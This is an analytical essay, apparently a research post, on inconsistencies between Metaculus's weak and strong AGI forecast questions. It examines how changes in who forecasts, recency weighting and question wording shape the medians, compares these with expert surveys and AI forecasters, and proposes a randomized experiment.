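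Demonstration lag has the opposite effect. If the weak question stays open for years only because nobody tries *Montezuma's Revenge*, AI will become much more capable in the meantime, so the gap will be short if the weak question resolves late. A forecaster who expects this can give a gap median well below the spread without contradiction. Most of the crowd probably didn't have this in mind, but the medians alone can't rule it out.

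### What remains for definitions and forecasters

The title of question 9062 may have led some people to forecast a different gap. It puts "weak" in brackets, as "a (weak) AGI", and a hurried reader could think it asks about the time from AGI to superintelligence. People who follow AI often discuss that gap, and many expect AI to speed up its own development once it reaches roughly human level. An answer of two or three years to that question needn't conflict with a median for strong AGI that is years later than the median for weak AGI. The LessWrong author, who had looked at the question closely enough to write about it, was unsure which definition of weak AGI it used.

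The forecasters also differ between questions. The gap question had 357 forecasters in July 2026, against about 1,800 on the weak question, so by the platform's rule of thumb about 19 people can shift its median. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that the three groups might have different ideas about AI, and that people forget to update all their forecasts. Another thought too few motivated forecasters had exploited the arbitrage opportunities. But Metaculus isn't a market, so someone who spots a mismatch can only change their own forecasts, and question 9062 doesn't close until 2150.

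The medians have also moved inconsistently. Between the end of 2024 and summer 2025, the strong AGI median moved a year and a half later, while the weak AGI median moved only two months. Forecasters who saw superintelligence as something beyond strong AGI had a reason to lengthen the gap, or at least no reason to shorten it. Yet the gap median that Metaculus reported in July 2025 was a year shorter than in November. Over the next year, the spread between the strong and weak medians halved, but the gap median fell by less than two months. Either the forecasters on the gap question didn't share the crowd's changes of mind about strong AGI, or they never connected the two questions.

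In 2020, Matthew_Barnett asked an older gap question, number 4123 (*After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*), about the wait between weak AGI and a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions and need not act in the world. The median was 19.7 months in late 2024, 19.1 months in early 2025, when the question had 233 forecasts on Metaculus, and 22.4 months that October. This gap is shorter than the gap to full superintelligence, which makes sense because an oracle doesn't need a robot's body. The 149 people who had answered Haifisch's question by September 2024 gave a 77% chance that an oracle would come first.

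The upper quartiles fit less well. In October 2025 the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle and, on the page of Anthony's weak question, 135 months for full superintelligence. Forecasters were therefore more confident of getting the harder system within 135 months than the easier one, which is inconsistent unless an AI that can do everything doesn't count as an oracle. Subtracting medians can't explain this conflict, because both questions start from weak AGI and we can compare the curves directly. Different or inattentive forecasters are the more likely cause, and they may well explain part of the mismatch with the spread too.

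### *Montezuma's Revenge* in half an hour

The weak question gives an AI 100 hours of play to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when AI will do so in less than 30 minutes. In November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026. The weak question's median, at last reading, was 17 October 2027, so forecasters expected AI to meet all of the weak question's criteria, including the easier 100-hour limit, almost eighteen months after it met the 30-minute limit alone.

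This is possible because the weak question has other requirements. Under the component forecast, the chance of success at the 30-minute game reaches 50% in April 2026. Success at the 100-hour version should be more likely by then, though perhaps not by much if "learning to play" requires less than exploring all 24 rooms. For the weak question to reach 50% at the same time, the remaining criteria would have to be nearly certain to be met, and someone would have to demonstrate them all without delay.

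It is less clear which requirement accounts for the extra eighteen months. In Mollick's tally on Blockchain News, the Atari game was the only requirement not yet met. If forecasters agreed, the delay has to come from the limit on SAT exams, the single-system rule or the demonstration lag. The single-system rule is the most plausible obstacle, because a program built only for Atari games might satisfy the 30-minute question without bringing the weak question closer to resolution. General agents had visible trouble with games. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes OpenAI's computer-using agent struggling with spatial relationships and contrasting colours.

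An eighteen-month delay is also close to the fifteen-month lag that best reconciled the movements of the two medians in winter and spring 2024–25. This match is less impressive because the component forecast is unreliable. It came from only 62 people, and about nine of their forecasts carried half the weight.

Many of those forecasts also seem to have been out of date. In December 2024 the median on Metaculus was 27 July 2025, seven months away. By August 2025 it was 28 February 2026, about six months away, and in November it was between five and six months away. Only four people had joined in those eleven months. The lower quartile displayed in August was 27 March 2025, so a quarter of the probability was on dates at least four months in the past. A few forecasters may have thought that some program had already succeeded unnoticed, but most of that probability probably came from people who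 hadn't returned to the question.

If we remove the dates that had already passed, the August median moves from February 2026 to about the beginning of 2027. The same correction in November would probably put the median in spring 2027, about half a year before the weak median. So neglected forecasts could account for around two thirds of the eighteen months, and the other criteria and the lag for much less.

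Forecasters have misjudged this game before. In early 2021, 35 people predicted the best score that a machine-learning model without built-in knowledge of the game would reach by February 2023. The median on Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) was 1.08 million points, but the result was 43,791, the lowest value on the question's scale. Apparently nobody improved the record in those two years, although AI advanced quickly. The crowd still earned about 156 points for its forecast, which suggests that its curve also had a sharp peak at the bottom of the scale, evidently because some forecasters had allowed for the possibility that no one would try.

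### The Loebner silver medal

The component question for the weak question's Turing test is of little use as a check. It asked when the Loebner Prize would award a silver medal to an AI that passes the test. Only five people forecast on it, and their median was July 2031. Metaculus closed the question in March 2025 and resolved it as ambiguous.

Taken literally, the five forecasters' date for meeting one criterion was more than four years later than the weak question's median at the time for meeting the entire list. But the two events differ. Any test of the type that would win the medal can count for the weak question, while the component question could resolve only if an actual contest awarded one, so a chatbot could have been good enough for years without resolving it. Old forecasts also distorted this date. At the end, 10% of the probability was still on dates before 20 October 2021.

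## Separating changes of mind from changes in who forecasts

A community forecast can move even if every forecaster keeps the same view. The Metaculus FAQ gives an example of three people forecasting a yes-or-no question. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. On the second day Cedar joins with 20%, which lowers the community prediction to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it drops to 50%, 20 percentage points below where it started.

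A spread depends on two groups of forecasters, and the membership of either group can change. So before we read a move in the spread as a reaction to news, we need to know whether the same people made the forecasts before and after.

### How newcomers and old forecasts move a spread

Suppose five people forecast on both AGI questions. The numbers are invented, and each forecast is a single date.

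| Forecaster | Years to weak | Years to strong | Own spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| E | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| **Median** | **5** | **9** | **4** |

Four newcomers then forecast only on the weak question, and expect the event in one, two, two and three years. The weak median drops from five years to three while the strong median stays at nine, so the spread grows from four years to six. This looks just like the effect of criterion news, such as a chatbot that has learned *Montezuma's Revenge*, but there was no news and the original five haven't changed their views.

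If the newcomers also forecast on the strong question, and give three, four, five and six years, the strong median drops to six years and the spread shrinks to three. Under the threshold model, this would imply that AI is a year further along and improving a third faster. The same four people can therefore widen or narrow the spread, depending on whether they forecast on one question or both.

Recency weighting makes the effect larger. The newcomers are four of the nine forecasters (44%) on the weak question, but Metaculus's weights would give them 68% of the influence.

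Existing forecasters can also shift a median without changing their forecasts. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that resubmits a person's old forecast as a new one. This doesn't affect their score, but it gives their forecast more weight in the median, which favors recent forecasts. Someone who expects AGI soon and reaffirms only their forecast on the strong AGI question pulls that question's median earlier. The two AGI questions have separate pages, so reaffirming a forecast on one doesn't refresh the other. If Metaculus put them in a question group, one click would refresh both.

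Active users can also shift one question's median before the other's just because they visit that question's page first. The spread then changes for a few days or weeks and goes back once they update the other question.

### April 2022: new forecasts or new forecasters?

The weak median moved more than ten years earlier in the weeks around the PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Chinchilla announcements. On 12 April, in the comments under Leong's post, Basil Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had moved their dates or new ones with earlier dates had joined. The number of forecasters on the weak question had grown 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. Another commenter, AllAmericanBreakfast, counted about 60 newcomers in the previous few days, so most of the month's arrivals came while the median was falling. A commenter under Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super short AGI* also thought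 readers should take the inflow into account.

The 70 newcomers increased the number of forecasters by only about 25%, but they had at most about 87% of the total weight, if they all forecast after everyone else's latest update. If 70 existing forecasters updated in the same weeks, mixed in with the newcomers, the newcomers' share was about half. So the median for weak AGI could have dropped to the early 2030s without any of the original 284 changing their minds, provided that the newcomers expected weak AGI around then.

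People who joined only the weak question can't explain why the strong question's median also moved earlier by about twelve years. Either a similar influx of new forecasters joined the strong question, whose forecaster count for that month is unknown, or existing forecasters revised their dates on both questions.

AllAmericanBreakfast suspected that hype about the new papers, panic on LessWrong and extra attention from Astral Codex Ten's author had influenced the new forecasts. The commenter allowed that the forecasts might have been thoughtful, but thought they might also have come from panic and following the crowd. The question was long-term and had no financial incentives, and an early date on this subject can signal that you belong to a group.

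Herding can affect both existing and new forecasters, and it doesn't always speed up a fall in the median. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that early forecasts don't anchor later ones, but both AGI questions had been open for well over a year by then. Newcomers could see the current median, and anyone who copied it added weight to that date and slowed the fall. Herding could drive the median down only if people followed the direction of its movement or somebody else's opinion, such as Yudkowsky's pessimistic post from earlier that month.

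Halperin thought that both kinds of change carry information, and that in a real-money market they would be equally informative. This is a reasonable defence of the new median as a forecast, since someone who joins after reading the PaLM paper may know more about language models than the average person who forecast in 2020. But it doesn't help us measure a reaction to news. The 70 newcomers may have expected AGI by 2032 for years and only visited the page because of the announcements. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to look up an AGI forecast after a striking result, so news can attract an unrepresentative group even if it doesn't change anyone's mind.

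### Two questions that grew at different speeds

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the strong question's median moved 21 months earlier, while the weak question's moved only two. Changes in who was forecasting may also explain part of these shifts. A demonstration lag of about fifteen months could explain the difference between them, but so could more new forecasters joining the strong question than the weak one.

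The strong question had 1,437 forecasters in Metaculus' copy from 22 December and 1,499 two months later. The weak question grew about half as fast. It had 1,554 forecasters on Anthony's page in December and, if it grew at its average pace over the following months, gained about 30 by late February. Newcomers could therefore have had up to 56% of the weight on the strong question, but only about a third on the weak one.

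Newcomers could have brought the median to April 2030 without holding extreme views. If we draw a straight line between its quartiles, December's strong-AGI forecast put about 40% on dates before April 2030. If the combined curve is a weighted average and earlier forecasters didn't change their minds, newcomers with 56% of the weight would have needed to put about 58% on those dates.

The same inflow made Metaculus discount old forecasts faster on the strong AGI question than on the weak one. If someone forecast on both questions on 22 December and didn't return, two months later their forecast on the strong question had at most 45% of the weight of the newest forecast on that question, while their forecast on the weak question could still have almost 70%.

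The strong question kept gaining forecasters faster than the weak one. The weak question had 1,674 forecasters in Anthony's copy from the end of August, and by late October Anthony's page showed about 1,700 for it and 1,800 for the strong question. Over ten months the strong pool had grown by about 25% and the weak pool by about 9%. Even allowing for rounding, more than a hundred people who joined the strong question did not join the weak one in the same period. Some had probably forecast on the weak question earlier, which would increase the overlap between the two groups. Others may never have forecast on it.

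These counts are less useful for explaining why the strong median moved later by more than three years between February and October 2025. About 300 people joined in that time, and the newest 300 of 1,800 forecasts can have as much as 98% of the weight. That limit is too high to rule out much, so the check works only over short periods.

Automatic withdrawals can't have removed many forecasts from the two AGI questions unless a lot of people had chosen a much shorter period in their settings than the default of about eighteen years. The timing of a rule change had made withdrawals look like a possible cause of the spread, because Metaculus announced "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal" on 18 June 2025, in the same month that the spread was above six years.

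### Following the same people

The best remedy is to follow people who forecast on both questions. Choose one day before the news and one after, and keep everyone who had a forecast on both questions on both days. Each person's own spread is their strong median minus their weak median. Then recompute the two community medians from this group alone, with equal weights, and split the change in the published spread into two parts:

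$$\Delta S_{\text{published}} = \Delta S_{\text{matched}} + \Delta S_{\text{pool}}$$

The matched part comes from people who revised their forecasts. The pool part is everything else: newcomers, people who forecast on only one question, and shifts in the recency weights. In the invented example, newcomers to the weak question raise the published spread by two years. The matched spread and all five personal spreads stay the same, so the pool part accounts for the full two years.

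Each forecaster's own spread could show whether the spreads differ across the quartiles because individuals are uncertain or because forecasters disagree with each other. If most forecasters kept their expected wait for strong AGI at three times their wait for weak AGI, whatever the news was about, that would suggest they weren't considering the questions' criteria.

In this analysis, someone who has changed their mind but hasn't returned to the site looks like someone who still holds the old view. The analysis should therefore be repeated with only those who updated or reaffirmed both forecasts between the two days. That group will be smaller and keener than the rest of the crowd.

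Economists have the same difficulty with surveys. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) studies an inflation survey in which more than 130 forecasters have taken part, most of them irregularly. It uses a core panel of 16 for its main analysis and checks the results with a panel of 20. Participation seemed to vary with the state of the economy, and the panel was often least stable when uncertainty mattered most. AI news probably has a similar effect on Metaculus, bringing in new people in the weeks we want to study. A matched group removes those people from the calculation, but it can't show how they would have reacted had they been there before. It also can't detect herding, because a regular who follows the crowd does change their forecast.

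Metaculus has the necessary records but restricts access to some of them. When Metaculus (2023) launched its API, which lets programs fetch data from the site, it advertised aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. A later guide to the API describes a download for each question with a file of "individual and aggregated forecasts". The analysis needs an identifier that links one person's forecasts across both questions, but only users on an approved list can select particular user IDs. Researchers can ask Metaculus for private data.

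*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* uses the site's data to test whether a few accomplished forecasters do better than the full community prediction on yes-or-no questions. That comparison also requires separating a crowd into groups. Nobody appears to have published a matched analysis of the weak and strong AGI questions.

### Checks that need no personal data

The API also provides an unweighted aggregate, in which every standing forecast counts equally, so newcomers can shift its median only so far. If each forecast is again treated as a single date, and all 70 newcomers of April 2022 gave absurdly early ones, the unweighted median would have moved from about the 142nd-earliest of the 284 old dates to the 107th. If it moved further than that, existing forecasters must have changed their dates too. If the weighted median dropped by ten years and the unweighted one hardly moved,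 the newest forecasts caused most of the fall.

Each entry in the API's history also gives a start time and the number of forecasters behind it, which is much more precise than the rounded count on the question page. Metaculus showed "1.9k" forecasters for the strong question in the July 2026 reading and again around the start of December, though the question's median had moved earlier by almost seven months. Rounding could hide nearly a hundred newcomers, who together could carry up to 69% of the weight.

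With the full history, we could also measure the delay between the two medians' moves. If people react to an announcement on both questions, the medians should move within days of each other and the new spread should last. If a few active users get to one question first, the spread should soon return to its old value. The recorded pairs of medians are too far apart in time to measure this delay. In 2025, the strong median moved by June and the weak one by October, but the passing of time alone could explain that gap.

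*Kairosis* (2024) offers a more systematic way to date such shifts, designed for Metaculus tournament data in which individual forecasters aren't identifiable. The method replaces calendar time with a "forecaster clock" that advances with each forecast, so a short period with many forecasts can count for more than a long period with few. It then looks for points where the forecasts change. It could show whether the crowds on the weak and strong AGI questions shifted at the same time, but not whether the same people were forecasting before and after.

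Public statements by named forecasters are a rough substitute for a matched group. Most of the people FutureSearch followed moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Like the Metaculus community, some moved them later during 2025, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Peter Wildeford. New arrivals can't affect one person's date, so the later Metaculus dates in 2025 probably reflect at least some real changes of mind. But FutureSearch gives only one AGI date per person, so we can't use it to measure the spread between anyone's weak and strong AGI dates.

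A prediction market should be less vulnerable to an influx of excited newcomers, because traders who disagree can bet against them. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic complaining that Metaculus users can't size their bets, so someone who knows nothing about a subject counts as much as an expert. The most a sceptical regular can do is reaffirm their forecast, which restores its weight but can't increase it beyond that of one forecast, however confident they are or however often they reaffirm.

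If a market with the same criteria moved along with the Metaculus median, changes in who forecasts on Metaculus would be a less likely cause of the movement. The obvious market to compare is Manifold's copy of the strong question, but its date hardly moved in the year to April 2026. Hardly anyone has traded to correct its price, so the price may be stale.

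## Wording effects in surveys, tournaments and AI forecasters

Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, noticed that the medians for the weak and strong AGI questions on Metaculus had "more or less moved together", and inferred that they follow AI progress in general rather than the tasks on either list. But the same pattern would appear if forecasters answered each question's title rather than its listed tasks, or if a wave of newcomers forecast on both questions. Platform medians can't separate these explanations because people choose which questions they answer and when, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides this.

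If a survey assigns its wordings at random, the groups that see them differ only by chance, so changes in who forecasts can't explain a gap between their answers. The gap still combines the difference that the events justify ($J$) with the framing effect ($F$). But a researcher can pick two wordings of one event, which makes $J$ zero, or two events where one implies the other, which fixes the sign of $J$.

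Asking the same people both questions also removes differences between groups and needs fewer respondents. But people who see both wordings may adjust one answer to fit the other. Someone who has just answered the weak question may give a date a few years later for the strong one only because it is obviously harder.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that random subsets of respondents saw different versions of the questions. One version, with 1,714 answers, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than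 human workers. The other, with 774 answers, asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", although "full automation" sounds as if businesses must actually deploy the machines.

The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can already do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later, which makes $J$ zero or negative:

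$$F = S - J \ge 69 \text{ years}$$

The first edition, in 2016, had the same problem. Its two dates were 2061 and 2138. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the second as 122 years after 2016.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Those dates are 4 and 14 years from 2023, a ratio of 3.5, close to the 3.9 at the 50% dates. On Metaculus, the December 2024 pair had ratios between 3.6 and 3.8 at the three quartiles. The close match is partly luck, but the survey's two descriptions of nearly the same achievement produced a similarly steady ratio to Metaculus's two lists of requirements, only one of which includes a robot. A steady ratio of three or four is therefore poor evidence that forecasters have weighed a real difference between two events.

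The exact size of the 69-year gap isn't very reliable. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so a median 93 years away depends heavily on the curve the researchers fitted beyond the last answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The ten-year gap at the 10% level doesn't depend on extrapolating beyond the last answer.

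Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but offer several possibilities. Only the question on high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That difference can't plausibly account for much of the gap. Linear interpolation between the 10% and 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence gives it a probability of about 30% by 2037, when full automation reaches only 10%. If disruption alone explained the difference, respondents would have to expect it to derail AI before 2037 in about two cases out of three.

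Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". But when the survey asked them to name an occupation that machines would take over last, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, and few of the people who gave those answers can have been thinking about robots.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Respondents first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be automated late. They had therefore just thought of a hard case when they were asked for a date for full automation. The strong question's model car could have a similar effect, leading forecasters to give a later date than the difficulty of assembling it warrants.

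Alexander's explanation is that most people have no settled opinion on such questions and form one on the spot. In a 2010 poll, more Americans supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". Many of the AI researchers had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about when human-level AI would arrive, so small changes in wording could have large effects on their answers.

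Grace's 2025 FAQ on the survey's methods defends asking its questions in several ways. Earlier editions had shown that answers depend on wording, so later ones kept every version and reported the differences. Asking nearly identical questions each year also makes it possible to measure change. Governments have to act on some guess about the future, and a large group's stated guess is often better than an official's unstated one. These are good reasons to run the survey, but they don't justify quoting the 2047 estimate without the 2116 one.

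Changes over time are evidence against the idea that researchers derive their general dates from their dates for specific tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for 32 listed tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the two general dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier. The hardest tasks, which set the general date, may not have been on the list, but the date for one listed task is also hard to reconcile with the idea. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. That was three years after they expected machines to do everything better than people.

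The opposite failure can also occur, where the event changes but the answer doesn't. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in 2019 when machines would collectively outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The median answer was 2060, compared with 2061 in a 2016 survey that set a much higher bar, "every task". The comparison is weak because the surveys were three years apart and had different respondents, but one would expect a larger gap between "almost all tasks" and "every task".

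All of these forecasts are now out of date. Sarma and colleagues still used 2047 as the survey figure in April 2026, although the answers come from autumn 2023. The newest edition of the survey ran in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. Its median date for AI solving a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), but OpenAI published the solution to one in September 2026.

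### Asking for a year or for a probability

The AI Impacts survey contains a cleaner test because it also varied the answer format while keeping the event the same. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away for the group that gave years and 34 years away for the group that gave probabilities. Here $J$ is exactly zero, so the whole 17-year difference is a framing effect. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally, and Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

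Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that AI would pass a Turing test before 2030 on a question that asked for a probability, and about 55% on a similar question that asked for a date. In the survey, people who gave probabilities for a deadline expected AI later than people who gave dates, so the same effect would have made the first figure lower than the second. The format therefore probably didn't cause the gap, which makes the expert judges and the different forecasters more likely explanations.

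### One tournament, several wordings

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months of 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts forecast long-term risks. One question asked when a single AI system would meet four criteria. Three of these (a two-hour adversarial Turing test, exam questions and programming problems) resemble criteria in the strong question, and the fourth replaces its model car task with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another question asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The last three rows of the table come from a survey of participants after the tournament. All the figures are in Hadshar's summary.

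| Wording | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI that meets the four criteria (50% date) | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| "AGI" by 2070: cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the economy as much | 13% | 25% |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070: world output grows more than 15% in a year | 3.8% | 16% |
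| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2100 | 3% | 10% |

Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' two probabilities that Bostrom will call something AGI gives 50% around 2077, seventeen years after their date for the four criteria. For the experts it gives 50% around 2056, ten years after their date. Some delay is reasonable, since Bostrom may require more than a Turing test, exams and an Atari game. But forecasters may not have thought much about him. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so a 75% probability by then makes sense only if the question allowed for a substitute or forecasters overlooked his age.

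The two questions also differ in format. Forecasters gave dates for the four criteria and probabilities for the Bostrom question. This difference could explain the entire gap, since it alone doubled the forecast wait in the AI Impacts survey, and the superforecasters' wait for the Bostrom question was only about one and a half times their wait for the criteria. About thirty superforecasters answered each question, but they were not necessarily the same people.

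The last two rows of the table are better evidence on whether people answer the title or the criteria. Both questions describe the same event, but one calls it "transformative AI" and has a deadline thirty years earlier. The probability by 2100 cannot be lower than the probability by 2070, yet the 58 experts gave 16% by 2070 with the label and 10% by 2100 without it. For the 23 who specialised in AI, the figures were 15% and 5%. The label seems to have influenced the answers more than the definition beside it, or the unlabelled growth question made people think about economic history instead of AI. The superforecasters had almost the same median both times, so experienced forecasters may be less susceptible to the wording, or too sceptical of such growth for the label to matter. Respondents to the follow-up survey were not paid for accuracy and may have answered quickly.

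The same survey asked whether participants agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. About 61% of the experts agreed, but only 36% had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher. Among superforecasters, the shares were 38% and 26%. The two extra years can't account for these differences. Hadshar writes that the forecasters' views "appear inconsistent".

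A newer panel shows how little we learn about wording effects when the forecasters change too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, using a definition that covers only non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens by then, a date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. On Metaculus, the June 2026 median for the strong question, which includes a robot, was February 2033. The panel's dates are at least fourteen years later, although a definition without physical work should be met sooner. The gap could come from the need for the panel to agree, the panel's caution, or the self-selected crowd on Metaculus.

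### AI forecasters as readers of the criteria

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). A researcher can test hundreds of wordings on it in one day, each in a fresh session with no memory of the others, whereas human respondents remember the question they have just read.

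*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out rules that such answers should obey. If $F(P)$ is the probability the forecaster gives to statement $P$, four of the rules are

$$F(P) + F(\text{not } P) = 1$$

$$F(P) = F(Q) \quad \text{if } P \text{ and } Q \text{ mean the same}$$

$$F(P) \le F(Q) \quad \text{if } P \text{ implies } Q$$

$$F(P) + F(Q) = F(P \text{ or } Q) + F(P \text{ and } Q)$$

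The third rule is containment, which the strong question nearly satisfies with respect to the weak one. Fluri and colleagues proposed related monotonicity tests, such as checking whether the probability of an event ever falls when the deadline moves later. The experts' answers about economic growth would fail that test.

The rule about paraphrases could reveal title effects directly. A researcher would keep the strong question's criteria, change "general AI" to "weakly general AI" or "system X", and ask for the probability by 2030 each time. Any systematic difference is a framing effect. The questions with "or" can also measure the loophole from *Montezuma's Revenge* and the SAT exams. If a forecaster obeys the rules, its probability $\varepsilon$ that the strong question resolves while the weak one stays open equals $F(\text{weak or strong}) - F(\text{weak})$.

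These tests don't require waiting for AGI, but a bad forecaster can still pass them. One that answers 50% to every question satisfies all four equations. A forecaster that responds only to the word "weakly" would also pass the containment test, because it would always put the weak system first.

On ordinary questions, AI forecasters are now about as good as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five AI agents among the top ten in the summer Metaculus Cup.

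AI forecasters are weaker at conditional questions, where they would be most useful for studying the AGI spread. One such question is when a strong system would arrive if a weak one appeared in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute had found AI forecasters significantly worse at these questions about a year before Alexander (2026) described the field in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the best superforecasters were still ahead on them.

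Human and AI forecasters have also often predicted AI progress poorly. In early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later, so beliefs about when AGI will arrive apparently have little connection with skill at forecasting benchmarks.

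A researcher can still measure wording effects with a forecaster that always predicts AGI too late, if its bias is the same for every wording. But underestimating the rate of progress stretches the spread in years, as the threshold model shows, so the ratio between the predicted waiting times is the safer measure. An AI that searches the web will find the Metaculus medians and may copy the difference between them, so the researcher has to block those pages.

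With that done, an AI forecaster could help estimate $J$. We could delete the model car from the strong list, then the Turing test, and see how far each deletion moves the forecaster's date. The result would be one careful reader's opinion of what the criteria justify, which we could compare with the human spread. We would still need human participants to learn how people on Metaculus read the questions.

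### An experiment for the platform questions

The simplest adequate design has four groups. Each respondent is randomly assigned one of the two titles, "weakly general AI" or "general AI", and one of the two lists of criteria to go below it. Everyone answers in the same format without seeing a community median. A fifth group sees the "general AI" title and its list with the model car criterion removed. The explanations predict different results across these groups.

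| Comparison | Forecasters answer the title | One capability, two thresholds | Each criterion priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "General" instead of "weakly general", same list | Later | No change | No change |
| Strong list instead of weak list, same title | No change | Later | Later |
| Strong list without the model car | No change | Somewhat earlier | Much earlier, if the car comes last |
| After a robot builds the car | Same shift for both lists | Similar news effect for both lists | Earlier only where the car is on the list |

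Real respondents will probably show a mixture of effects, and the experiment would measure how much each contributes. If the title doubles the predicted wait and the list adds another half, most of the spread comes from wording.

This needn't require thousands of people. For a fair chance (80%) of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each side of a comparison needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

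people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of their waits and $\delta$ is the logarithm of the factor we want to detect. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, so that about two thirds of people are within a factor of 2.7 of the typical answer. With 264 people across the four main groups, 132 see each title, and the experiment could detect a title that lengthens the wait by about 40%. The format effect in the AI Impacts survey was a doubling.

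On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 264 experts and superforecasters answered one question about AI's impact on society twice, nine months apart. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These small shifts in the averages hid larger individual changes, with 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one.

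Repeating the AGI experiment in the same way would show how people react to news. Each respondent keeps the same wording in every round, so that nobody can compare the lists. For people who saw the same title, the quantity of interest is

$$D = (\text{strong}_{\text{after}} - \text{strong}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{weak}_{\text{after}} - \text{weak}_{\text{before}})$$

where each term is the average date from people who answered both rounds. After a robotics result, a clearly negative $D$ would mean that forecasters had taken the model car into account. After news about *Montezuma's Revenge*, $D$ should be positive. General news is less useful here, because a faster rate of progress also changes the spread. Someone who hasn't seen the answers should classify the news before the analysis. In the final round, respondents could answer the other wording as well, which would give each of them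 a personal spread.

Rewarding respondents for accuracy is difficult because they would have to wait until 2030 or later for payment. The 2022 tournament used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. That could backfire in this experiment, because a respondent who expects others to skim the criteria would earn more by skimming them too. It would be safer to pay a flat fee and ask for a short written reason for each date, which would also show how many people mention the car.

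The institute already surveys its panel every month, so a round would usually fall within weeks of any announcement. The comparison of titles and lists would be ready after the first round. The test of news about the criteria would have to wait until a company shows a robot that has built a model Ferrari or a chatbot that has explored all 24 rooms.
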